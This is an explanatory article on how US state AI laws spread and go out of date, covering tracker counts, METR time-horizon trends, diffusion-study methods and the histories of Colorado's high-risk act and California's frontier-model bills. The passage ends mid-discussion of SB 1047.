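# How AI laws spread between jurisdictions, and whether sunset clauses, technical standards and mandated reviews keep them current

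## What a regulatory patchwork is and why AI rules go out of date

Dozens of legislatures have recently begun writing laws specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union has one general act, while China has issued a series of narrower regulations. The US Congress has passed no general AI law, so the states write their own. A company that operates in several of these jurisdictions must follow different rules for the same activity, a situation known as a regulatory patchwork. Each rule is also based on the technology as it stood around the time the rule was adopted. A rule has ossified when the facts change but the rule does not, because amending it is slow or difficult.

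### One chatbot in five states

A small company that sells a companion chatbot, a program designed to provide company through conversation, would face different rules across the United States. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by the startup advocacy group Engine, describes several of them. Washington requires the bot to identify itself as non-human and to respond when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm. Oregon lets individuals sue. Georgia's law also covers chatbots that sit inside another company's platform. If the company markets its bot for mental health, Utah requires a clear notice before the conversation starts. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) adds that Utah offers suppliers of these bots an affirmative defence, which they have to prove themselves, if they maintain a governance policy. Tennessee goes furthest. By Engine's account, its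 SB 1493 makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets private plaintiffs claim $150,000 in damages. Engine has an interest in making the burden look heavy, and a court may well read the statute more narrowly.

Some of these rules cost the company more to follow than others. It can write one warning strict enough for both Washington and Utah and show it to every customer. Rules on training can cost more because the company trains a single model for all states. If Tennessee's law applies to training done outside the state, the company must build a second model, change the product for customers in Oregon as well, or leave Tennessee.

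Laws can also grow more alike, which is called convergence. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic ones. Most build on two laws that California and New York passed a year earlier. They share core duties to tell users that the bot is not human and to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The parties differ on age checks and parental supervision, where Republican-backed bills are usually stricter. We cannot tell from the similarity alone whether the later states copied the earlier ones or responded independently to the same problem. Political scientists who study policy diffusion (how one government's adoption of a policy changes the odds that another adopts it) spend much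 of their effort on telling the two apart.

Suppose that by 2028 the company's bot mostly acts for its users, booking appointments and writing to their landlords. A statute that requires a warning at the start of a conversation would still bind the company, and users would still see the warning, but the landlords would not. All five states would then have to amend their statutes, and nothing would oblige them to make the same changes.

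### Why the counts of AI laws differ

MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker run by a firm that follows state bills for its clients, lists 1,208 AI bills from all 50 states in 2025, up from 635 in 2024 and fewer than 200 in 2023. Gluck and colleagues, writing for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025. The counts differ because they cover different bills. MultiState includes bills on task forces, budget items, facial recognition and self-driving cars. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could change how companies build or use AI, leaving out those that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes or fund workforce training. IAPP (2026), a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures, the legislatures' own association, counted 589 bills aimed at the private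 sector.

| Tracker | What it counts | Bills, 2025 | Laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,208 | 145 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, via IAPP | Private-sector AI bills | 589 | not given |
| Gluck and colleagues | Bills likely to affect companies, to October | 210 | around 9% of bills |
| Babwah Brennen | Enacted AI laws, with data-centre laws kept apart | not given | 159 |

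The date of the count matters too. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, report roughly 100 new laws in 38 states for 2025. That looks like a mid-year figure, because Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 39 states on 1 July 2025 and 46 by December.

Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported over 800 bills by 20 March 2026, and Engine reported more than 1,500 by the middle of the year. States had passed 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 at the same point in 2025, and only 29 states had passed any. Babwah Brennen suspects that federal pressure explains part of the drop. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to sue over state AI laws and told officials to explore withholding broadband money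 from states with "onerous" ones. The evidence for such an effect is thin so far, since the states that held back do not differ obviously from the others by party or by the broadband money at stake.

People arguing about state AI laws choose the number that suits their case. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills when he argued that the states were running in fifty directions. Institute for Family Studies (2026) disputed that argument using a late-2025 edition of MultiState's tally, in which 136 bills had become law and 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, give a better idea of what state AI bills do. They picked 3,124 AI bills out of about 1.45 million state bills and used a language model to sort them, with human checks. They found that 61.7% were regulatory and one in four only set up a task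 force, a study or a report.

For the chatbot company, 26 is a more relevant figure than 1,208, but whether the laws conflict matters more than how many there are. Complying with 26 identical laws would cost the company little more than complying with one, while two conflicting laws could keep it out of a state.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the mismatch between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. The EU's AI Act is the usual example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the negotiators had to draft a new chapter to cover such models. But existing law can sometimes be applied quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT about four months after its release, using the EU's privacy regulation, which does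 not mention chatbots. The pacing problem is worst for statutes that describe a particular product.

Waiting until the technology settles does not solve the problem, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits depend on the technology and changing it is hard. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In a single session, Tennessee's legislature both acted early, with its felony statute, and put off acting, with SB 1700, which commissions a study of chatbot regulation. A quarter of the bills Langehennig and Roney studied set up task forces or reports, which mostly amount to waiting.

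The dilemma is sharpest if a government can decide only once. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, so that acting early on poor information does less damage. The difficulty then becomes how to correct a decision, which most American states usually do by passing another bill.

### Legislative calendars and the growth of AI capability

A new bill has to wait until the legislature is in session, and most states have finished for the year by July. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. According to MultiState, 23 of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, unfinished bills died and had to be reintroduced.

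The best-known measure of AI progress to compare with that calendar is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. To estimate it, METR times paid, skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of $2^{t/3.6}$ in *t* months, which is about 10-fold in twelve months and 1,024-fold in thirty-six.

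The older trend, about seven months per doubling between 2019 and 2025 according to METR (2026), makes a useful comparison.

| Wait | Months | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to a session opening in January | 6 | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| One year | 12 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| July 2026 to January 2028 | 18 | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| One biennial session to the next | 24 | 100-fold | 11-fold |
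| Three years | 36 | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

The 18-month row corresponds to a law on the most advanced models that Illinois passed in 2026, which requires outside audits from 2028. If the length of tasks that models can handle kept growing at the current rate, the first auditors would examine models that handle tasks about thirty times longer than the models legislators knew when they voted.

Task length does not measure risk, however. A chatbot can encourage a teenager to self-harm without having a long time horizon, and a duty to say "this is a machine" remains just as relevant when the machine gets better at software. The arithmetic matters mainly for laws about the most capable models, where the worry is what a system could do with days of skilled work in, say, a computer network. Even there it needs care, because METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.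 A researcher who co-wrote the original study, writing for METR (2026), put time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. He added that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate. Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are 10-fold increases.

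Estimates of how fast METR's time horizons are growing have held up better than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the timings shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

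Work inside the AI companies poses a more serious challenge. OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's easily checked ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations in METR's style, at 80% success, are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A fixed ratio of 33, or five doublings, would only delay the forecast, since real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months and then follow the same curve. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied, and that would change the forecast itself.

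The rate could also rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is probably in large part because AI now does some of the research. A figure like "1,000-fold" is too uncertain to put in a bill's findings. But even if the measure doubled only every seven months, as it did before, it would be about eleven times higher at each session of a legislature that meets every second year.

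### Four questions about any way of revising a law

Drafters who expect this sort of change put devices into the law to handle it. The devices look very different on paper, and four questions make them comparable:

- What triggers a change?
- How long does the change take?
- Which parts of the law can change?
- What happens if nobody acts?

Colorado shows how AI rules change through ordinary legislation. In 2024 the state passed a broad AI act requiring risk-management programmes and impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, the governor signed a replacement built around notice and disclosure. Political pressure and a federal lawsuit, which the Justice Department joined, prompted the change, and developments in AI played little part. The replacement came two years after the original, which is quick by legislative standards. The legislature could change any part of the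 act, including its core duties, so companies that had prepared for the 2024 version had prepared for a law that never took effect. If the legislature had done nothing, the old act would have stood, subject to the court's decision.

Lawmakers have several ways to try to keep AI rules current. Some laws on the most capable models impose duties above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation, and may let an agency move that threshold while the duties stay fixed. In the EU, a delegated act lets the European Commission amend non-essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. The EU also leaves technical detail to standards bodies, which can run late, as they did before it postponed part of the AI Act in 2026. A review clause requires someone to evaluate the law by a set date, but the law continues unchanged if the legislature ignores the evaluation. A sunset clause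 ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a law due to end in an even-numbered year would expire unless members renewed it the year before or in a special session called by the governor.

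## How laws spread between governments and how the spread is measured

Braun and Gilardi (2006) define policy diffusion by the interdependence of governments' choices. The companion-chatbot laws that states passed in 2026 are a case of diffusion if those states were following California and New York, but of convergence without diffusion if each state acted on its own. Gilardi (2016) calls convergence a useful complement to the study of diffusion but not its subject.

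If states copy each other's AI laws, an outdated definition in an early law will turn up in later ones, and a company can guess next year's bills by reading this year's. If states respond separately to the same problem, each state's own politics is a better guide to its future bills.

### Four reasons to follow another government

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, describe four ways in which one government's law can affect another's. In learning, officials adopt a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. In economic competition, they respond to the effects of a neighbour's policy on their own economy. In imitation, they copy a government they look up to because they want to resemble it, whatever the policy does. In coercion, a more powerful government pressures them to adopt a policy. Learning and imitation are easy to confuse. The paper illustrates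 learning with a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing somebody burn a hand on it, and imitation with a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

The order of adoption doesn't show whether later governments learned from earlier ones or competed with them. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Nevada became the first state to authorise self-driving cars in 2011 and that a handful of others followed. Those states may have drawn on Nevada's experience, or they may have wanted the same test fleets and the jobs that came with them.

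Shipan and Volden therefore looked for a case in which each mechanism would produce different evidence. They chose antismoking laws on government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. The table gives the sign they expected from each mechanism and the size of the effect when they tested that mechanism alone. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Few cities adopt a law in any one year, so tripling the odds nearly triples the chance of adoption.

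| Mechanism | Sign in the data | Change in a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | More of the state's population already lives under such local laws, near or far | Up 49% for each extra 10 percentage points |
| Economic competition | Cities within 10 miles lack the law and could take the city's customers | Down 33% for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure |
| Imitation | The nearest larger city has the law | Three times as high |
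| Coercion | The state has its own law, or bars local ones | Down 26% with a state law, down 94% if the state bars local laws |

When they put all four into one equation, the imitation effect shrank most, from tripling the odds of adoption to raising them by about 58%. Much of what had looked like copying a nearby big city was learning from cities across the state. They also tested timing. Imitation should fade quickly, because officials who want their city to resemble a leading one act at once or move on, while evidence about a policy stays useful for years. When they lagged every measure by two years, the imitation effect fell by nearly half and the learning and competition effects by less than a quarter.

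The weak point is the measure of learning, which counts the people already living under a law. This shows that officials had an opportunity to learn, but not that they did. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by noting that cities seldom repealed antismoking laws and that public-health research had found them effective. AI laws have no such record yet. Colorado, for example, replaced its broad AI act before it took effect, so nobody could learn from its results. A count of people covered by AI laws would therefore measure the popularity of those laws at least as much as evidence that they work. The problem extends beyond smoking laws. Gilardi (2010) judged that studies of diffusion usually fail to separate learning, competition and emulation convincingly.

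Competition between governments would probably work differently for AI too. A diner can avoid a town's smoking ban by driving to the next town, but a company that sells chatbots to people in Oregon has to follow Oregon's law wherever its offices are, so it gains little by moving. A law that covered only model training done inside the state would give a developer a better reason to leave. President Trump's order to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws is a clear attempt at coercion.

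Interest groups complicate this picture because they can supply the same text to many governments at once. A model bill is a template that a group, a company or a uniform-law body writes for legislators to introduce. According to *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025), coordination among activists, interest groups and policymakers is a key mechanism behind the distinct patterns in how policies spread across American states. The paper gives the example of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state legislators and businesses that has backed laws on subjects from economic development to voter identification. If two states introduce the same template, one can appear to have copied the other even if neither sponsor read the other's bill. Legislators and officials also meet through national associations, so ideas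 can reach a state from distant states as easily as from neighboring ones.

### Event history analysis

*State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) introduced the field's standard statistical method for studying policy diffusion. Earlier researchers had studied either a state's own characteristics or the influence of its neighbours, but seldom both in one model. Berry and Berry used both to estimate the chance that a state that had not yet adopted a policy would do so in a given year.

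The data take the form of one row per state per year. Each row records whether the state adopted that year, along with its finances, politics and neighbours at the time. Once a state adopts, it drops out, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The states still in the data make up the risk set, and their yearly chance of adopting is the hazard rate. In a simplified notation, the model is

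$$P_{it} = \Phi(\alpha + \beta X_{it} + \gamma N_{it})$$

$P_{it}$ is the chance that state $i$ adopts in year $t$, given that it has not done so before. $X_{it}$ stands for the state's own traits, some of them measured a year earlier so that the adoption cannot affect them. $N_{it}$ is the number of bordering states that adopted before year $t$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, $\Phi(0)$ is 50% and $\Phi(-2)$ is about 2%. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures the neighbour effect. If its estimate is indistinguishable from zero, there is no evidence in the data that neighbours matter.

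The two researchers' lottery data covered 48 states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery, to 1986. About 3% of the rows were adoptions. A state was more likely to adopt in an election year or when its residents had higher incomes, and less likely if many residents belonged to fundamentalist churches. Each neighbour with a lottery added about 0.25 to the sum inside the brackets.

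For a state with average income, church membership and public finances, in a year when it elects a governor, the factors other than neighbouring states add up to about −2.22.

| Neighbours with a lottery | Sum inside the brackets | Chance of adopting that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.22 | 1.3% |
| 1 | −1.97 | 2.4% |
| 2 | −1.72 | 4.2% |
| 4 | −1.22 | 11% |

Most states have an election year only once every four years, and the chance of adopting a lottery is lower in the other years. Over a whole four-year cycle, the estimates combine to about a 3% chance of adoption for the state with no lottery next door and about a 25% chance for the state with four neighbours that have lotteries.

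Berry and Berry also concluded that neighbours matter more when a state already has its own reasons to act. In the year after an election, four neighbours raise the chance of adoption only from 0.1% to 2.2%. But their formula would have produced this pattern from almost any data, because it has no separate term for the combination of neighbours and elections, and the curve $\Phi$ is nearly flat at its lower end, so adding neighbours changes the chance little when it is close to zero.

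A positive $\gamma$ also does not show why neighbours matter, because it combines several effects. States compete for lottery money, since people who live near a border can buy tickets in the next state. Officials can also learn from a neighbour's lottery what to expect, and its example makes adopting one easier to defend to voters.

### How independent states can look like copiers

A more basic objection is that a neighbour effect may appear even when governments do not influence one another. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which governments choose policies over two periods without knowing at first how well each policy works. In one version each government learns only from its own experience, while in the other governments also learn from one another's experiments. The two versions predict many of the same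 patterns, so according to the paper, much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Researchers can look for tests of whether governments learn from one another in the cases where the predictions differ.

The simplest error is to mistake the effect of a shared shock for spread between states. Suppose that each state had a 2% chance a year of passing an AI law before ChatGPT came out and a 20% chance a year afterwards, and that no state influenced another. Two years after the release, more than a third of the states would have a law, and a state with four neighbours would have about an 83% chance of bordering at least one of them. If a researcher pooled all the years, nearly all the observations of states with an adopting neighbour would come from after the release, while many of those without one would come from before it. Neighbours would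 therefore appear to matter a great deal, although in this example they have no effect.

A researcher can remove this error by comparing places in the same year, as Shipan and Volden did by adding a separate term for every year. The lottery equation has no such terms, so part of the 0.25 may reflect a national trend. More than half of the 27 states that had lotteries by 1986 adopted them from 1981 onwards, when neighbours with lotteries were common anyway.

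Year terms do not correct for a shock that hits one region harder than another. Neighbouring states often share industries, television markets and voters with similar views, so a scandal at a local employer could prompt bills on both sides of a border even if neither state copied the other. Berry and Berry included the state's own traits in the same equation, which should reduce a false neighbour effect to near zero. This works only for traits that a researcher thinks of and can measure.

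### Measuring copied text

Shared wording is more direct evidence of copying. Two legislatures may each decide that chatbots should identify themselves, but they are unlikely to write the same forty-word sentence by chance. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) searched for shared passages in about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures between 2008 and 2015, including bills that never passed.

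Their algorithm, Smith-Waterman, comes from molecular biology, where it matches genetic sequences. It adds points for each pair of matching words, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and returns the stretch of text with the highest score. One of their examples pairs an Alaska bill with a North Carolina bill, both containing the phrase "compact for a balanced budget". If each match adds 2 points and each mismatch or gap subtracts 1 (values chosen here for illustration), those five words score 10. Starting the passage earlier, at "is amended by adding", brings in one gap and two mismatches but raises the number of matching words to 13. The longer passage scores 23, so the algorithm keeps it.

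Comparing every pair among 500,000 bills would take about 125 billion comparisons, so the team used a search engine to find the 500 most similar bills for each bill and scored only those pairs, leaving out pairs from the same state. Most of the roughly 225 million pairs they scored shared little text. Half scored 18 or less, about 1.3 million scored above 100, and some 43,000 scored above 1,000.

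Legislative boilerplate could still inflate the scores, since half the bills in a country may open with the same enacting formula. The team adjusted each raw score $S$ with

$$S^{*} = S\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\right)$$

where each $c_i$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the vocabulary of the matched passage resembles that of one of 1,000 randomly chosen matches. A passage in standard legal phrases, with an average resemblance of 0.8, would see a score of 100 fall to 20. One about tax credits for solar panels, with an average of 0.2, would keep 80.

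Linder and colleagues then tested whether high scores indicate similar policies. They took 34 tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped bills by subject, and checked how well the scores predicted which bills shared a table. Predictions based on scores above about 100 were usually right (high precision), but they missed nearly all the pairs that shared a table (low recall). On a combined measure of precision and recall, the method reached 0.17, against 0.15 for a simpler comparison of vocabulary and 0.06 for guessing. Some of the misses occurred because the tables group bills by subject, and two bills on the same subject may propose quite different things.

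For another test, they used a network that earlier researchers had inferred from the order in which states adopted policies in more than 100 areas. If one state had often followed another over 35 years, the expected score for shared text between them was about 46% higher. They also compared the ideologies of the bills' sponsors. Ideology made almost no difference for a typical pair of bills, but the sponsors of the pairs with the most shared text tended to be politically close.

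The scores also differed by party. About 0.66% of pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. The paper attributes this to the Republican party being organised around one ideology and the Democratic party being a coalition of separate interests. The difference disappeared at a threshold of 1,000 but returned at higher thresholds.

Low recall limits the method on any subject, including AI. Although a high score is good evidence that two bills have a common source, a low score is only weak evidence that they don't, because a legislative drafter may take an idea from another state and rewrite every sentence in the local style.

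### The evidence on AI bills

Parinandi and colleagues used event history analysis to model each state's yearly chance of adopting an AI law. Their data covered 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. States were not significantly more likely to adopt an AI law after a bordering state or a politically similar state had done so. Neighbours had no significant effect on the introduction of bills either. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was higher. States with larger economies and those under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt one, but these results were weaker.

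This is weak evidence against diffusion because the test could easily have missed an effect. The team listed 15 explanatory variables but had at most 27 adoptions from which to estimate their effects. Berry and Berry also had 27 adopting states, but they used seven variables and studied one well-defined policy over 23 years. The AI team also counted all AI laws as the same event, including Utah's partnership between universities and companies and Colorado's ban on discriminatory insurance algorithms, although a state that passed one would hardly be copying the other. The data end in August 2022, before ChatGPT and before most of the laws that now concern companies.

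The text of AI bills has had closer study. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a joint report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three model bills:

- a template on automated decisions that the human-resources software company Workday reportedly wrote and promoted;
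- the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published in December 2023;
- ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, finished in August 2024.

The report split every bill into sentences and compared those of at least ten words. It scored the similarity of two sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences of the model bill scored 80% or more against it. The counts by year and place come from the report's chart.

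| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5; Illinois, New York and Massachusetts 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

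That makes 25 matches, or about 1.4% of the 1,804 bills, and slightly less if any bill matched two templates. This percentage understates the importance of the model bills, because most AI bills cover other subjects. More than 500 concern deepfakes and other generated content, and about as many set up task forces. Pham and colleagues place 319 bills in the category covering audits, impact assessments and notices for high-risk systems. If all 21 bills resembling the Workday or Lawyers' Committee text belong there, they make up about 7% of that category.

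The method probably undercounts as well. The researchers cut the 245 longest bills to the passages around their AI keywords, which left 23% of the words on average, though long templates are likely to appear in long, comprehensive bills. The threshold of ten matching sentences can also miss similarities that readers notice. Connecticut's SB 2 fell below it, although reporters at the news site The Record listed the bill in 2024 among six state bills similar to Workday's text. The method can also overstate similarity, because changing "shall" to "may" hardly affects a sentence's score but turns a duty into an option.

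The closest match they describe is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but omits its section on data security. Both the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU endorsed the bill, so the ACLU had a stake in one of the three texts it was comparing.

The matches also do not show who copied whom. Four bills introduced in 2023 resemble a Lawyers' Committee template that was not released until December of that year. The comparison used each bill's latest version, so sponsors may have added the similar language after the template came out. The template may instead have borrowed from existing bills, or both may have drawn on an older source.

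A comparison with three templates cannot detect a state that copies another state's law directly. Kim's 2025 doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, comes closer to testing this by comparing the texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 with one another. Some similar bills were earlier texts that legislators had reintroduced in the same state, and others were duplicates within a single session. Bills from different states discussed AI in similar ways, but Kim found only limited reuse of text from one state's session in another state's later one. A 2026 conference summary, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, which covers a similar set of bills over the same years, reports that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions.

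One reason bills are reintroduced is that some legislatures do not carry unfinished bills over to the next year, so a sponsor who wants to try again has to refile the text. Totals such as the thousand AI bills people cite in arguments therefore count some proposals several times. Linder and colleagues left pairs of bills from the same state out of their main analysis, so their scores would not reflect this repetition.

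### Does one bill spread everywhere?

Some scholars expect a "California effect", in which AI rules adopted in California spread to other states. The text evidence gives little support to the idea that legislatures pass nearly identical bills. If that were common, Kim should have found long passages shared across states, and the model bills should have appeared in more than a few statehouses. Legislators may still borrow an idea and write their own text. None of the three methods can rule this out, because the neighbour test was too small, the ACLU and Brown team compared bills only with templates, and text matching misses paraphrase.

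Templates do spread where they are easy to adopt. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice on AI in schools that 35 states and Puerto Rico had published by August 2026. This guidance is not binding, and an education department can issue it without a legislative vote. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cited TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes a toolkit for schools. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, while Utah and West Virginia adapted it.

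States learned less from one another directly. Twenty-one of the documents cited another state, for a total of 61 citations, mostly to states that published early, such as Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. The citing state adopted something specific in only 8 of the 61 cases, as when North Dakota used North Carolina's roadmap. California published its guidance in September 2023, a month after Oregon, but only four states cited that guidance.

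States in the same region were no more alike in the sources they cited than states in different regions. A neighbour term like the one in the lottery study would therefore have shown no effect here, even though Wyoming had copied a whole template. For the same reason, the lack of a neighbour effect in Parinandi and colleagues' study does not rule out influence from a national organisation that works with legislators in many states at once.

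The text studies of AI bills also stop in 2025, so they do not cover the chatbot laws of 2026. Most of those laws build on the California and New York laws, so they may share more wording than the older bills did. Until somebody compares them, the best guess is that states copy definitions from each other more readily than duties. That would help the chatbot company a little, because reading one state's definition might tell it whether several states' laws apply to its product. It would still have to look up what each law requires.

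## Three families of American state AI law

Comparing the text of bills shows how much wording states share, but not why one kind of AI law passes in state after state while another fails. The histories of three groups of bills help explain that. The first sets broad rules for AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The second covers safety at companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The third covers companion chatbots. By July 2026 the broad rules had mostly failed, three large states had nearly identical laws on frontier models, and governments of both parties had passed chatbot laws.

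### Broad rules on high-risk decisions

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It applied to companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision, or was a "substantial factor" in one, in a field such as education, employment, health care, housing or insurance. The central duty was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias against people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but warned that it would "create a complex compliance regime". *AI Policy Contagion*, published by R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, quotes his warning approvingly.

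Legislators in other states took up the idea, but none enacted it in Colorado's form. Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad high-risk bill. In 2025 the state's Senate passed a much reduced version, mostly about transparency, but Gluck and colleagues report that it did not become law. In 2026 the legislature passed a different package, SB 5. It combines rules on chatbots and young people with a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test products under relaxed rules. According to LexBlog, it also addresses software for employment decisions, one of the areas a broad law would have covered.

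Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI, HB 2094, but the governor vetoed it in 2025. The state's 2026 law, HB 797, only orders a study of whether independent organisations could check AI systems against best practice. Texas legislators also promoted Colorado's model, by R Street's account, but the act they passed in 2025, HB 149, instead prohibits certain uses of AI, largely by government. A company that corrects a violation and follows a recognised risk-management framework can use that as a defence.

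Gluck and colleagues put about 11% of the 210 bills they tracked in 2025 in the high-risk category. Only five of those got beyond one chamber, 19 never moved past introduction, and no state passed a new broad law. Colorado's terms spread more widely than its duties. "High-risk" and "consequential decisions" shaped laws in Utah and Montana, as well as laws on government use of AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas.

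Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI act from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the Justice Department later joined the lawsuit. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, 17 days later.

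The replacement takes effect in January 2027 and applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers less software than the 2024 act because it is limited to tools that process personal data to produce results such as predictions or recommendations. It still reaches employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). Small businesses that use these tools have lost their exemption, according to Alston & Bird. The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new duties apply at the point of decision and include notice before use, keeping records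 for three years, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct errors and human review (Particle News, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*).

Under the 2024 act, for example, a large landlord who uses software to score applicants would have had to look for bias in the scores and try to prevent it. Under the 2026 law, the landlord has to tell applicants about the software, explain a rejection, and let applicants correct mistakes and have a person review the decision. If the software scores one racial group lower than another, applicants have to rely on general anti-discrimination law.

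The broad model has not disappeared completely. In June 2026, New York's Senate passed S 1169, which targets algorithmic discrimination and requires independent audits of high-risk systems, and sent it to the Assembly. Elsewhere, legislators have been regulating one industry at a time. Babwah Brennen counts at least six new laws in 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI, in states as different politically as Iowa and Washington. Colorado passed one too, requiring a qualified person to make the final decision whenever AI recommends denying a claim.

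### Safety laws for frontier models

California's first attempt at a frontier safety law was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and $100 million to train, as well as some cheaper models that developers had adapted by further training. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing power would have had to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could prove just as dangerous.

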